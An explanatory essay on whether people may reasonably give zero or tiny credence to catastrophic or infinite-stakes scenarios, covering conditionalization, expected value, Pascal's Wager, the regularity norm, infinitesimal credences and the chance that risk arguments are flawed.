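# Assigning zero to unlikely catastrophes and infinite stakes, or staying agnostic about them

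## What it means to give a scenario no weight

A tail scenario is a possibility that would matter enormously if it were real, but that people consider very unlikely or whose probability nobody can confidently estimate. Human extinction is the usual example. Eternal reward or punishment is a religious one, and decision theorists have added odder ones, such as a stranger who promises astronomical benefits in return for a wallet. Philosophers who study belief (epistemology) and choice (decision theory) disagree about how a reasonable person should treat such scenarios.

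Suppose two colleagues at a malaria charity hear that some catastrophe could kill everyone alive. One says it will not happen, the other says she doesn't know, and both go back to working on malaria. They act the same way but have to justify it differently. The first has made a claim about the world and has to explain why she is so sure of it. The second hasn't, but she has to explain why not knowing leaves her free to carry on as before.

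Physicists had an argument of this sort in early 1939. Leo Szilard had just learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons, and he feared this could lead to a chain reaction and then bombs. He wanted Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the idea. Szilard writes in *Reminiscences* that Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and their colleague Isidor Rabi asked him why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a "remote possibility". Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard adds that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing the possibility down and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. If Szilard remembered the exchange correctly years later, Fermi dismissed the idea even though he gave it one chance in ten.

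### Credence and learning

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jackson explains in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity* that 0 stands for certainty that the claim is false and 1 for certainty that it is true, so someone who believes a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Fermi's credence in a chain reaction was 0.1, if he meant what he said.

People should update their credences when they get new evidence, and the standard rule for doing so is conditionalization. When a person learns E, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E.

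new credence in H = old credence in H, given E

According to *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, the idea behind conditionalization is that learning should reflect past suppositions. If someone would have been 0.7 confident of rain supposing the barometer fell, she should be 0.7 confident of rain once she learns that it fell and nothing more.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into simple steps. Suppose a driver hears a rattle and divides her credence among a loose exhaust (0.5), a stone in the wheel (0.3) and a failing bearing (0.2). She looks underneath and finds the exhaust tight, so she lowers her credence in that explanation to 0. She then multiplies the other two credences by the same factor so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.6 for the stone and 0.4 for the bearing. She still considers the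 stone one and a half times as likely as the bearing.

An explanation that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0, because multiplying 0 by any factor gives 0. The charge that a zero credence is dogmatic starts from this fact.

### Expected value and the step from tiny to zero

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Jackson's example is a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $49.50 (half of $100 minus half of $1), and declining has an expected value of $0, so a person who maximizes expected value takes the bet even though she may well lose her dollar.

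The same calculation can make very small probabilities matter a lot. In *Correspondence*, Parfit (1981) was answering writers who thought that a utilitarian should ignore tiny chances and therefore had no reason to vote. He used an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Because the result would affect some 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of the vote is twice what the better candidate would bring the average American. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit also considered a nuclear engineer. A person may reasonably ignore a one in a million risk that something she does will kill a single stranger, but few people would call an engineer silly for worrying about the same risk of killing a million people.

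Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a measure costing the equivalent of 100 lives would remove the risk completely. The measure breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is 1.25 in 100 million, because that probability times 8 billion equals 100.

| Credence in the catastrophe | Expected loss of life | Is the measure worth 100 lives? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | Yes |
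| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Yes, 80 times over |
| 1.25 in 100 million | 100 | Break-even |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | No |
| 0 | 0 | No, nor at any lower cost |

Rounding one in a million to "basically zero", as many people would in conversation, removes 8,000 expected deaths from the calculation here and reverses the decision. Lewis (2023) points out in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks of that size.

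The measure isn't worth taking in either of the last two rows, so a person can turn it down without being certain of anything. But the two credences would lead to different decisions if engineers found a way to do the job for the equivalent of 5 lives. Someone with a credence of one in a billion should then accept the measure, while someone with a credence of zero would still have no reason to.

The example favors precaution by assuming that a measure removes the risk completely, which real measures rarely do. A measure that removed only half the risk would break even at 2.5 in 100 million. But the example also counts only people now alive, and including future generations would make the break-even point much lower. Lewis also notes that this kind of arithmetic becomes hard to believe at extremes. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10⁴⁰ units of value has the same expected value as 10²⁰ units for certain,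 yet few people would treat the two alike when making a decision.

### Pascal's Wager

The best-known argument that depends on whether a credence is zero comes from the notes of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician. He argued that people should "wager" for God, which commentators read as believing, or as taking steps towards belief. He claimed that wagering is the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the argument as a table, in which *p* is the person's credence in God and *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are finite values of any size.

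| | God exists (credence *p*) | God does not exist (credence 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The argument combines the table with two premises and a short calculation. The premises are that rationality requires *p* to be above zero and that it requires a person to maximize expected value.

Wager for God: (*p* × ∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₁) = ∞

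Wager against God: (*p* × *f*₂) + ((1 − *p*) × *f*₃) = a finite number

An infinite value outweighs every finite one, so the verdict is the same whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion. It changes only when *p* is zero, whereas in the example with 8 billion lives it changed at 1.25 in 100 million. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, take zero times infinity to be zero, so for someone whose *p* is 0 the infinite reward drops out of the first line. She then compares only *f*₁ with *f*₃, a religious life with a secular one in a world without God, and may prefer the secular one.

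The colleague who said "I don't know" can avoid the premise that *p* is above zero in another way. Pascal wrote that "Reason can decide nothing here." Hájek and Jackson consider a person who accepts this and assigns no probability at all to God's existence. She has no probability to multiply the infinite reward by, so her expected value is undefined and the argument cannot begin.

A person can sometimes decide what to do without any probabilities. The encyclopedia's entry on the Wager imagines a magician's coin about which the bettor knows nothing, not even whether it has two heads. A correct guess wins $1, but someone has offered her an extra $1 for betting on heads, whatever the result. Heads then pays $2 if the coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails, while tails pays $0 and $1, so she should bet on heads. Choices about catastrophes seldom include an option that is at least as good in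 every case. If the disaster was never coming, whoever adopted the 100-life measure is 100 lives worse off than whoever declined it, so neither choice meets that standard. Someone who assigns no probability to the disaster needs a further principle to choose between them.

### Four ways to dismiss a scenario

The colleague who said the catastrophe will not happen may have meant any of four things, and her attitude to the 100-life measure helps show which.

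She may have meant it literally, in which case her credence is zero: she is certain that the scenario is false. She will refuse the measure however cheap it gets, and she has no reason to pay for research into the risk either. The question for her is about evidence. What has she seen that rules the thing out altogether? Hájek and Jackson give a warning from mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is either necessarily true or necessarily false, and still they think that people with human limitations should not be certain of it either way. (A norm called regularity goes further and asks for a credence above zero in whatever is possible.)

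In *Don't Worry*, Sandberg describes a 1940 *Scientific American* article by J. Harrington, which reassured readers that uranium would not blow up New York. Harrington relied on a French experiment in which the reaction died out because the neutrons were too fast to sustain it. The French team had cautioned that this might hold only for their own set-up, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. Sandberg notes that people could change the conditions by slowing the neutrons down or choosing a different material. The experiment was therefore poor evidence that uranium could never explode, though it was good evidence about the one arrangement tested.

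But perhaps she was speaking loosely and has a very small credence rather than zero, just as Fermi had a moderate one when he said "Nuts!" At one in a billion, she rejects the measure at 100 lives and accepts it at 5. She too has to justify her credence, and the question is now whether she has enough evidence. One in a billion and one in a million sound similar but lead to opposite decisions in the table, so her reasons have to support the smaller figure specifically. Chappell, in *x-risk agnosticism*, doubts that many people can justify such confidence. He leans towards a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe this century, admits that such numbers are "basically made-up", and suggests that only someone who could put the risk below perhaps one in a million would be entitled to spend nothing on it. That threshold is also a rough guess, and the right one depends on what the spending would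 achieve.

A third possibility is that she gives the scenario zero decision weight. She accepts the probability of one in a million and the 8,000 expected deaths, but still leaves the scenario out of her decision. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* describes the usual method, which is to treat very low probabilities as 0 and then maximize expected value over what is left. More evidence about the size of the risk may not settle her dispute with a critic, because they may already agree about the risk and disagree only about how she should choose. She can fairly point out that every decision leaves something out. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, starts from the premise that rational deliberation requires identifying which possibilities are relevant to the problem at hand. Parfit would answer that a scenario with this many lives at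 stake is plainly relevant, and that nobody can plausibly claim "a very tiny chance is no chance at all". Unlike someone with zero credence, she can still learn from new evidence, and if it raises her credence to one in a hundred, the scenario comes back into her decisions.

Or she may not be attending to the question. She may never have asked herself how likely the catastrophe is, or she may have asked once, put it aside, and said "it will not happen" to change the subject. Saint-Croix (2024), in *The Epistemology of Attention*, treats attention as distinct from belief and credence, limited in supply and partly under a person's control. The colleague then has to defend how she uses her time. Sandberg's defence is that anyone who agrees to look into every risk that somebody takes seriously, even the summoning of demons, will find enough strange small risks to use up any amount of effort.

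But people can also avoid a question for worse reasons. Saint-Croix describes an old blanket that she declines to inspect because she is fairly sure it has flaws and would rather not know about them. She suggests that in much self-deception, people likewise avoid looking where they expect that looking would change their minds. So it matters whether the colleague put the question aside because she expected to find nothing or because she was afraid of finding something.

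The colleague who said "I don't know" is not certain that the scenario is false, and if she means what she says, she has not settled on a tiny credence either. She can still leave the scenario out of her decisions and spend her attention elsewhere. The two colleagues may therefore have gone back to working on malaria for the same reason. If somebody calls the one who said "it will not happen" dogmatic, she may reply that she never thought it impossible and is merely busy. That is a fair answer to the charge, but it withdraws her claim that the scenario will not happen.

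## Whether a credence of zero is dogmatic

Suppose the colleague stands by her claim. She says that she meant it literally and isn't too busy to discuss it, and that her credence in the catastrophe is zero. Philosophers' standard complaint about people like her is that they have left themselves no way of finding out that they are wrong.

1. A person should change her credences by conditionalization.
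2. If her credence in H is zero, conditionalizing on any evidence that had a positive probability leaves it at zero.
3. So no such evidence will ever lead her to think H even slightly likely.
4. A resolve never to change one's mind about an open possibility is irrational.
5. So nobody should give an open possibility a credence of zero.

Step 2 is a mathematical claim with a two-line proof. Let H be any hypothesis with a credence of zero, and let E be any evidence with a credence above zero.

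credence in (H and E) ≤ credence in H = 0

credence in H, given E = credence in (H and E) ÷ credence in E = 0

The first line holds because H and E together can't be likelier than H alone. The second follows from the usual definition of a conditional credence as a ratio, since zero divided by a positive number is zero. By the same reasoning, a credence of 1 stays at 1.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, except for truths and falsehoods of logic. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted people to assign a little probability, perhaps one in a million, even to the moon being made of green cheese. If they assigned it zero, even an army of astronauts returning with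 samples of the cheese would not change their minds.

Regularity is the norm that whatever is possible should get a credence above zero. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis (not the Lewis who wrote about Pascalian probabilities) both defended it in 1980 with what Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, calls the argument from stubbornness. David Lewis later compared a zero credence in something possible to "a firm resolve to never change your mind no matter what", which Tang quotes in *Regularity Reformulated*.

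The colleague may protest that she has made no such resolve, and that she would of course believe astronomers who announced that a huge asteroid was on its way. But then her credence was never zero, because her credence in the catastrophe must be at least her credence in the announcement multiplied by her credence in the catastrophe given the announcement. If she gives the announcement one chance in a million, and it would leave her half convinced, she already gives the catastrophe at least one chance in two million. That is forty times the break-even point for the measure that sacrifices 100 lives. She could still insist that the announcement would change her mind in some way other than conditionalization. But then she admits that she would treat the announcement as good evidence if it came, even though it is no evidence at all according to her present credences.

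### How much evidence a tiny credence needs

A critic of assigning zero ought to explain why one in a trillion is better, since the two sound much the same in conversation. They differ in how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind.

The odds of a hypothesis H are the credence in H divided by the credence that H is false. Conditionalization multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Evidence that is twice as likely if H is true as if H is false doubles the odds and counts as one bit.

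Suppose a stranger's coin is either fair or has two heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each toss that lands heads is one bit of evidence that the coin has two heads. Somebody who starts with odds of n to 1 against a two-headed coin reaches even odds after log₂ n heads in a row.

| Starting credence that the coin has two heads | Heads in a row for about even odds | Time at one toss a second |
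|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 20 | 20 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹² | 40 | 40 seconds |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 | 5½ minutes |
| 0 | No number is enough | Never |

A person at one in 10¹⁰⁰ needs only 292 more heads than a person at one in a trillion, so she is less closed-minded than she looks. But *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, points out that odds of 0 to 1 stay at 0 to 1 when multiplied by any finite ratio. The page adds that getting to 0 or 1 from anywhere in between would take infinitely strong evidence. This is a second problem for the colleague, because if she started with an open mind, no finite amount of evidence of this kind could have brought her to zero.

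In principle, this clears someone whose credence that the coin is two-headed is one in 10¹⁰⁰, but in practice evidence seldom arrives as hundreds of independent bits that favor one explanation over all others. Suppose she watches the tosses on a screen and allows a one-in-a-billion chance that the video is a fake in which every toss comes up heads. After about 30 heads, she considers a fake as likely as a fair coin, and after a few dozen more she is nearly certain the video is fake. But a fake and a two-headed coin predict heads equally well, so however many more she sees, she will still consider the fake 10⁹¹ times as likely as the two-headed coin. She would need about 302 bits of other evidence to consider them equally likely, and no ordinary inspection of a coin is that reliable. If she had started at one in 10¹², she would consider the fake only 1,000 times as likely, and a good look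 at the coin might provide the ten bits she would need.

So a credence above zero can still be dogmatic in practice, but its size alone doesn't determine whether it is. Any particular sequence of 332 heads and tails has a chance of about one in 10¹⁰⁰ if the coin is fair, yet when a careful friend writes down the sequence she got, it is reasonable to believe her. If she had made a mistake or invented the sequence, she could have written any of the others, so she would have been very unlikely to write this one. Her note is therefore extremely strong evidence. A tiny credence is dogmatic when the person who holds it can see in advance that no evidence they might realistically get would be strong enough to overcome it.

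### The argument from betting

Abner Shimony and John Kemeny offered a different argument for regularity in 1955. It assumes that a person's credence fixes the price she considers fair for a bet. If her credence in rain is 0.3, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 30 cents to her, and she should be willing to buy or sell it at that price. If her credence in H is zero, a ticket on H is worth nothing to her, so she should be willing to give it away. She would then have accepted a bet that she can lose but can't win, because she gains nothing if H is false and has to pay if H is true. The argument is the same whether the ticket promises a dollar or a million.

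A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and many philosophers think that anyone who would accept one has incoherent credences. The colleague is open only to a weak Dutch book, which loses in some possible case and gains in none. Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, doesn't think this should trouble her much, because she gives that loss a probability of zero. He has a point, since the argument will worry people who already think the losing case deserves some weight, and she denies that it does.

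Easwaran argues that she can keep her credence of zero and still refuse the bet. He rejects the assumption that a bet with an expected value of exactly zero must be fair. Expected value can decide between options when it differs, and another consideration can break ties. Handing out the ticket might cost her money and can't earn her any, so she declines.

In his lecture slides *Staying Regular?*, Hájek describes a choice between two options. One pays a million dollars if a dart lands on one exact point and nothing otherwise, and the other always pays nothing. If the dart has zero probability of hitting that point, both options have an expected value of zero, but Hájek would take the chance of a million. He considers this a counterexample to expected utility theory as usually interpreted.

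A tie-breaker makes little difference in the malaria charity case. Someone who gave a catastrophe a credence of zero, but had not ruled it out, would have a reason to accept an offer to remove the risk for free. If accepting meant sacrificing one life, or spending one dollar, she would refuse. So the betting argument gives her a reason to accept protection only when it is free.

Raising the stakes makes the argument feel stronger, but perhaps it shouldn't. Easwaran mentions a version by Timothy Williamson, in which a person with a credence of 1 in some claim should be willing to accept a penny now in return for being tortured if the claim is false. Hardly anyone would accept, but as Easwaran notes, hardly anyone would accept at a credence very slightly below 1 either, even if it were close enough to 1 for expected value to favor the bet. People seem to judge bets with extreme payoffs partly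 by something other than expected value, so their refusal of this bet isn't good evidence about the difference between a tiny credence and a credence of zero.

Tang finds a gap in the argument. A person might not have existed, so "I exist" could have been false, and Shimony would say she shouldn't be certain of it. But she can't lose a bet on her own existence, because she has to exist to bet. Being certain of a claim can make her lose a bet only if the claim could be false while she is betting on it.

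### What "possible" has to mean

Nobody can apply regularity without deciding which things count as possible, and Hájek finds trouble with every reading he tries.

Shimony meant logical possibility, which on a narrow reading covers anything that the laws of logic alone don't exclude. Hájek's counterexample is "Clinton is the number 17", which breaks no law of logic but which a sane person may still give zero credence. He adds that the axioms of probability aren't laws of logic either, so anyone following this norm would have to give some credence to the falsehood of the theory she was using. A defender could widen "logic" to cover everything that people can settle by reflection alone, such as whether a bachelor can be married. The norm would then allow zero credence that Clinton is the number 17, but a person still couldn't be certain that she exists.

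David Lewis seems to have meant metaphysical possibility, or what could have been the case in the widest sense. On this reading, a thinking being must give some credence to the claim that no thinking beings exist, because there could have been a world without any. Hájek considers that irrational. Tang points out that this reading is also too lenient. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything other than H₂O. If they are right, the norm allows someone to be certain that water is H₂O before any chemist has examined it, which is exactly the sort of certainty Cromwell's rule was meant to prevent.

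One could instead make possibility depend on the person. Robert Stalnaker counted as possible whatever is compatible with what she knows, and Hájek considers counting whatever is compatible with what she believes, or whatever she isn't certain is false. She can then be certain that she exists. But Tang gives the example of the claim that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE. A person may well believe this, and perhaps even know it, so she would be free to give it a credence of 1 although her evidence is far from conclusive.

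Reading "possible" in terms of certainty is no better for the critic. Once the colleague is certain that there will be no catastrophe, a catastrophe is no longer possible for her and she may give it zero, so every dogmatist satisfies the norm.

Tang's own proposal is that a person should give a claim a credence of 1 only if reflection alone shows that she couldn't do so and be wrong. Under this rule, she is allowed to be certain that she exists, and an omniscient God is allowed to be certain of everything. Nobody else is allowed to be certain about asteroids in 400 BCE. The colleague isn't allowed to be certain about the future either, because she could give the catastrophe a credence of zero and it could still happen.

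This is the best version for her critics, but it also applies to nearly everything people believe about the world. She could reply that she is no more dogmatic about the catastrophe than everyone else is about the year 400 BCE. The comparison doesn't help her much, because most people would give up certainty about 400 BCE as soon as somebody raised the question, and would lose nothing by it, while she has been asked about the catastrophe and still assigns it zero.

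### Darts and endless runs of heads

Tang admits that even his version has trouble with a dart example. If somebody throws an infinitely fine dart at random at a line one meter long, it has a 1/10 probability of landing within the middle ten centimeters, 1/1,000 within the middle millimeter, and in general 1/*n* within the middle *n*th of the line. The midpoint lies inside all of these stretches, so the probability of hitting it is below 1/*n* for every whole number *n*, and zero is the only ordinary number that small. Yet the dart might land there, since it has to land somewhere and the midpoint is as likely as any other point.

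Easwaran describes two more cases of the same kind. If someone could toss a fair coin forever, the probability of heads every time would be at most 1/2ⁿ for every *n*, since the first *n* tosses must all be heads. He considers physical constants a more realistic example. Experiments may narrow a constant to some range, but that range contains so many exact values that a scientist can't give each one a credence of even a trillionth.

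Some points must get zero whatever a person's credences are, even if they don't think the dart is equally likely to land everywhere. At most one outcome can have a probability above 1/2, at most two can have one above 1/3, at most three above 1/4 and so on, because the total can't exceed 1. The outcomes with a positive probability therefore fit in a numbered list. Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list contains every point on a line, so this one leaves some points out, and those get zero. Earman, who gives a proof along these lines, concludes that regularity can't be a duty here, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

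Examples with infinitely fine darts may not matter. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, agrees that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice, but says that other cases with a probability of zero do. He argues that scientists can handle these cases within ordinary probability theory by choosing a probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity. That may well be all a critic of the colleague needs, since the colleague didn't assign zero to an exact point on a line.

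### Infinitesimal credences

Skyrms and David Lewis knew about the dart and responded by allowing credences that are not real numbers. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed the hyperreals, number systems that contain the real numbers and also infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than 1/*n* for every positive whole number *n*. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg used hyperreals to give every landing point of a fair dart the same infinitesimal probability. The midpoint then has a credence above zero, as regularity requires.

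Hájek expects an arms race between defenders of regularity and their opponents. If a defender adds infinitesimals, an opponent can throw the dart at a line that also has hyperreal points, making the probability of hitting a single point smaller than every infinitesimal in the system. Pruss proved in 2013 that for any fixed number system, some set of possibilities is too large for every possibility in it to get a positive probability. Thomas Hofweber replies that nobody has to fix the number system in advance, and that one can always choose a system large enough for the problem at hand.

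Williamson (2007), in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, tried to show that infinitesimals fail even for ordinary coins. Suppose someone starts tossing a fair coin once a second forever, and someone else starts doing the same with another fair coin one second later. Call the probability that the first coin always lands heads *x*. The probability that it lands heads on every toss after the first is 2*x*, because the first toss is independent of the rest and has a one-half chance of heads. The second coin is tossed at the same moments as these later tosses, so its chance of always landing heads should also be 2*x*. But it also goes through an endless series of fair tosses, just as the first coin does, so its chance should be *x*. If *x* = 2*x*, then *x* is zero, even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed.

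Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, thinks the argument is mistaken. He thinks a corrected version shows that a basic property of shifted sequences of tosses fails once infinitesimals are allowed, but that regularity does not fail. A defender of regularity who accepts this must also accept that two fair coins have different chances of landing heads forever even though only their starting times differ.

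Easwaran has an objection that bears more directly on the charge of dogmatism. Ordinary evidence can't raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary level, just as it can't raise a credence of zero. Suppose a person has an infinitesimal credence in H and learns some E that had an ordinary positive probability. Her new credence in H is her old credence in H and E together, divided by her old credence in E. The first is no larger than her old credence in H, so it is zero or infinitesimal, and it remains so when divided by an ordinary fraction. If she suspected the stranger's coin to an infinitesimal degree, then 40 heads, 332 heads or a trillion heads would leave her suspicion infinitesimal. Only evidence with an infinitesimal (or zero) probability could raise it to an ordinary level. People who object to zero because ordinary evidence can't move it therefore can't offer an infinitesimal as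 the open-minded alternative.

Easwaran also doubts that anyone's credences could be infinitesimal. He assumes that a person's credences depend on physical facts about her and the world, and that real numbers can describe all those facts. Some function must then lead from those real numbers to her credence. But the basic axioms of set theory aren't enough to prove that any function leads from real numbers to infinitesimals. The proof also needs the axiom of choice, which guarantees that some things exist without giving a way to construct them. Easwaran finds it hard to believe that the link between people's bodies and their beliefs is that complicated. He thinks no physical fact could make one infinitesimal rather than another a person's credence. He grants that a defender of infinitesimal credences may dispute his assumptions about physics or the mind. His argument also covers only Robinson's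 numbers, so it might not apply to other theories of infinitesimals.

### Learning what had a probability of zero

The dart also causes trouble for conditionalization. If a person could somehow see that it landed exactly on the midpoint, she should become certain that it did. But her old credence in the midpoint was zero, so the ratio that defines conditional credence is zero divided by zero, which has no value. Earman thinks Bayesians (people who model learning as the updating of credences) have dodged this problem, since people can and do learn things they had given a probability of zero.

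Earman objects that regularity prevents the problem only until the person learns something. The driver with the rattle conditionalized correctly on what she saw under her car and ended up with a credence of 0 that the exhaust was loose, though it could have been. David Lewis imposed regularity only on initial credences, the ones a person would have before any experience. But if zeros are acceptable later, a zero isn't irrational in itself, and a critic has to ask how the person got it.

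One reply is that the driver shouldn't have lowered her credence all the way to 0. Perhaps the light was bad, and she should have been only 99 per cent sure that the exhaust was tight. Under a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, she then divides the 0.99 between the stone and the bearing in the old proportion of three to two, which gives 0.594 and 0.396, and keeps 0.01 for the exhaust. If her credences were regular before, they still are. Earman agrees that any good account of learning should allow for uncertainty like this, but he finds it self-serving to require it everywhere. He jokes that a person could protect her regularity by making all her observations by "dim, flickering candle light". He says that someone who claims that nobody ever learns anything for certain needs an argument for it.

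Another reply, which Hájek and Easwaran favor, is to treat conditional credence as basic, as Karl Popper did, instead of defining it as a ratio. A person can then have a credence of zero that the dart hit the midpoint and a credence of 1 that it did given that it did, so when she sees the dart there, she moves from 0 to 1. Earman objects that once she has updated, she has new credences of zero, and she needs new conditional credences in case something she now gives zero turns out to be true. Many different sets of conditional credences would fit what she now believes, and Popper's axioms don't determine which one she should choose.

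Whichever reply is right, the two-line proof covers only evidence that had a positive probability. Easwaran builds a dilemma on this. If people can learn things to which they gave zero, such evidence can raise a credence from zero. If they can't, as one may suspect about exact points on a line, it isn't stubborn to remain unconvinced of such things.

I̶t is a good answer for darts but a poor one for catastrophes.

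The colleague gives a positive probability to the evidence that could warn her, such as an announcement by astronomers or the first reports of a new disease, if only because scientists make mistakes. By the proof, none of this evidence can change her mind. She could change it only on learning something else to which she had given zero, and that would most likely be the catastrophe itself.

### One case among infinitely many, or ruled out

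Someone can give a claim a credence of zero without being certain that it is false. She may give zero to the dart landing on the midpoint because that is one of infinitely many possible outcomes, while fully accepting that it might happen. She may also give zero to the existence of a married bachelor, in this case because she has ruled it out.

Easwaran uses conditional credences to tell these attitudes apart. Suppose someone has a credence of zero both that the dart hit the midpoint and that a bachelor is married. If she learns that one of the two is true, she will conclude at once that the dart hit the midpoint. Her conditional credences in the two claims differ, even though her unconditional credences are both zero. Tang likewise suggests that regularity should be a norm about certainty, though he accepts that Bayesians would first need a way to represent certainty as something more than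 a credence of 1.

The charge of dogmatism applies to the person who has ruled something out without sufficient grounds. It doesn't apply to the person who gives the midpoint zero. She has a positive credence in every stretch of the line around it, however short, and ordinary evidence can make her nearly certain that the dart is within a millimeter of it. (Somebody who answers with a range of probabilities that starts at zero hasn't ruled anything out either.)

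The colleague can't justify her zero in the same way, by saying that the future can go in infinitely many ways and that her catastrophe is only one of them. "Everyone dies in a catastrophe this century" covers a whole range of exact futures, as "the dart lands in the left half" covers a whole range of points. Every point on the line has a probability of zero, yet the dart is certain to hit the line. Likewise, an asteroid of one exact mass that arrives at one exact instant may deserve zero, but it doesn't follow that asteroids in general do.

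The excuse is more plausible for Pascal's God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* describes a reply on which a person may give him an infinitesimal probability, because there are infinitely many possible gods and there is no reason to favor any one of them within some infinite group. Someone who assigns zero for this reason has not ruled him out, but she may not have to assign zero. If the gods can be put in a numbered list, she could give the first a credence of 1/4, the second 1/8, the third 1/16 and so on, which would leave half her credence for there being no god. She therefore has to explain why she should treat all the gods alike. If she gives each of them zero, the usual rule for adding probabilities also commits her to zero credence that any god on the list exists.

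### The strict atheist

A strict atheist claims to have ruled God out. She thinks the concept is incoherent, because a being who can do anything could make a stone too heavy for himself to lift, and then there would be something he couldn't do. She assigns God a credence of zero for the same reason she assigns zero to a married bachelor, and the number of rival gods doesn't affect it.

If she is right, regularity gives no reason to object. The norm forbids zero credence only in what is possible, and on Tang's version reflection alone would show that she can't be wrong. Cromwell's rule also makes an exception for logical falsehoods. If her argument contains a mistake, she is certain of something that might be false, and she breaks Tang's norm however careful she has been. So a critic can't show that she breaks the norm just by pointing out that her credence is zero. He has to find a fault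 in the argument about the stone, and many theists think they have found one. They say that omnipotence is the power to do whatever is possible, and that making such a stone isn't possible.

Her critic can also ask how sure she is that the argument works. As Hájek and Jackson warn about Goldbach's conjecture, a claim can be impossible without anyone being entitled to be certain that it is. If she allows even a small chance that the theists' reply succeeds (a form of model uncertainty), she can keep her credence in God at zero only if it would also be zero given that the reply succeeds. She would need a second argument for that, because the one about incoherence would have failed.

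I think it would still be unfair to call her resolved never to change her mind.

A voice from the sky would not convince the strict atheist, because a powerful being could produce one without being omnipotent, but finding a flaw in her argument might. Conditionalization doesn't describe that kind of learning well, since the standard theory assumes a person has already worked out everything that follows from her ideas. The strict atheist can therefore have a credence of zero and remain open to correction by argument. The colleague at the malaria charity can't use this defense. An asteroid or a disease that kills everyone is a coherent possibility, so she would have to base her zero on evidence about the world, and ordinary evidence can make a catastrophe very unlikely but can't reduce its probability to zero.

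## Very small credences and who must argue for them

Most people readily give up a credence of zero once somebody calls it dogmatic. The colleague at the malaria charity may now say that the catastrophe is possible but that its probability is at most one in a billion, which is low enough for her to keep refusing the measure that sacrifices 100 lives. But she needs a reason to say one in a billion rather than one in a million, and good reasons for numbers that small are hard to find.

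### When the argument for safety is wrong

Suppose she took her figure from a report by scientists who calculated a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it would be naive of her to adopt that figure as her own credence. The scientists worked out how likely the disaster is if their argument is sound, and they may have made a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe, let A be the claim that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the credence in X given A. Then

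P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The reader has to estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe is if it is flawed. Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument looks very solid and put both of these probabilities at one in a thousand.

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

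The result is one in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. This reverses the colleague's decision about the 100-life measure.

Once the scientists' own estimate is low enough, lowering it further barely changes the formula's result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a particle collider. The colleague still gets one in a million if she puts 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula instead of 10⁻⁹, or if the scientists call the disaster impossible.

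Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields as a guide to how often careful arguments contain mistakes. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but researchers using a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of doses wrong, even though they have every reason to get them right. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found flaws in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

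None of these rates is the one the colleague needs. A rounding error seldom makes a deadly experiment look safe, and physicists may be more careful than the average author in a medical journal. But if she keeps the one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster given a flaw, she has to put the chance of a flaw near one in a million to get back to about one in a billion. These records give no evidence that people argue that reliably.

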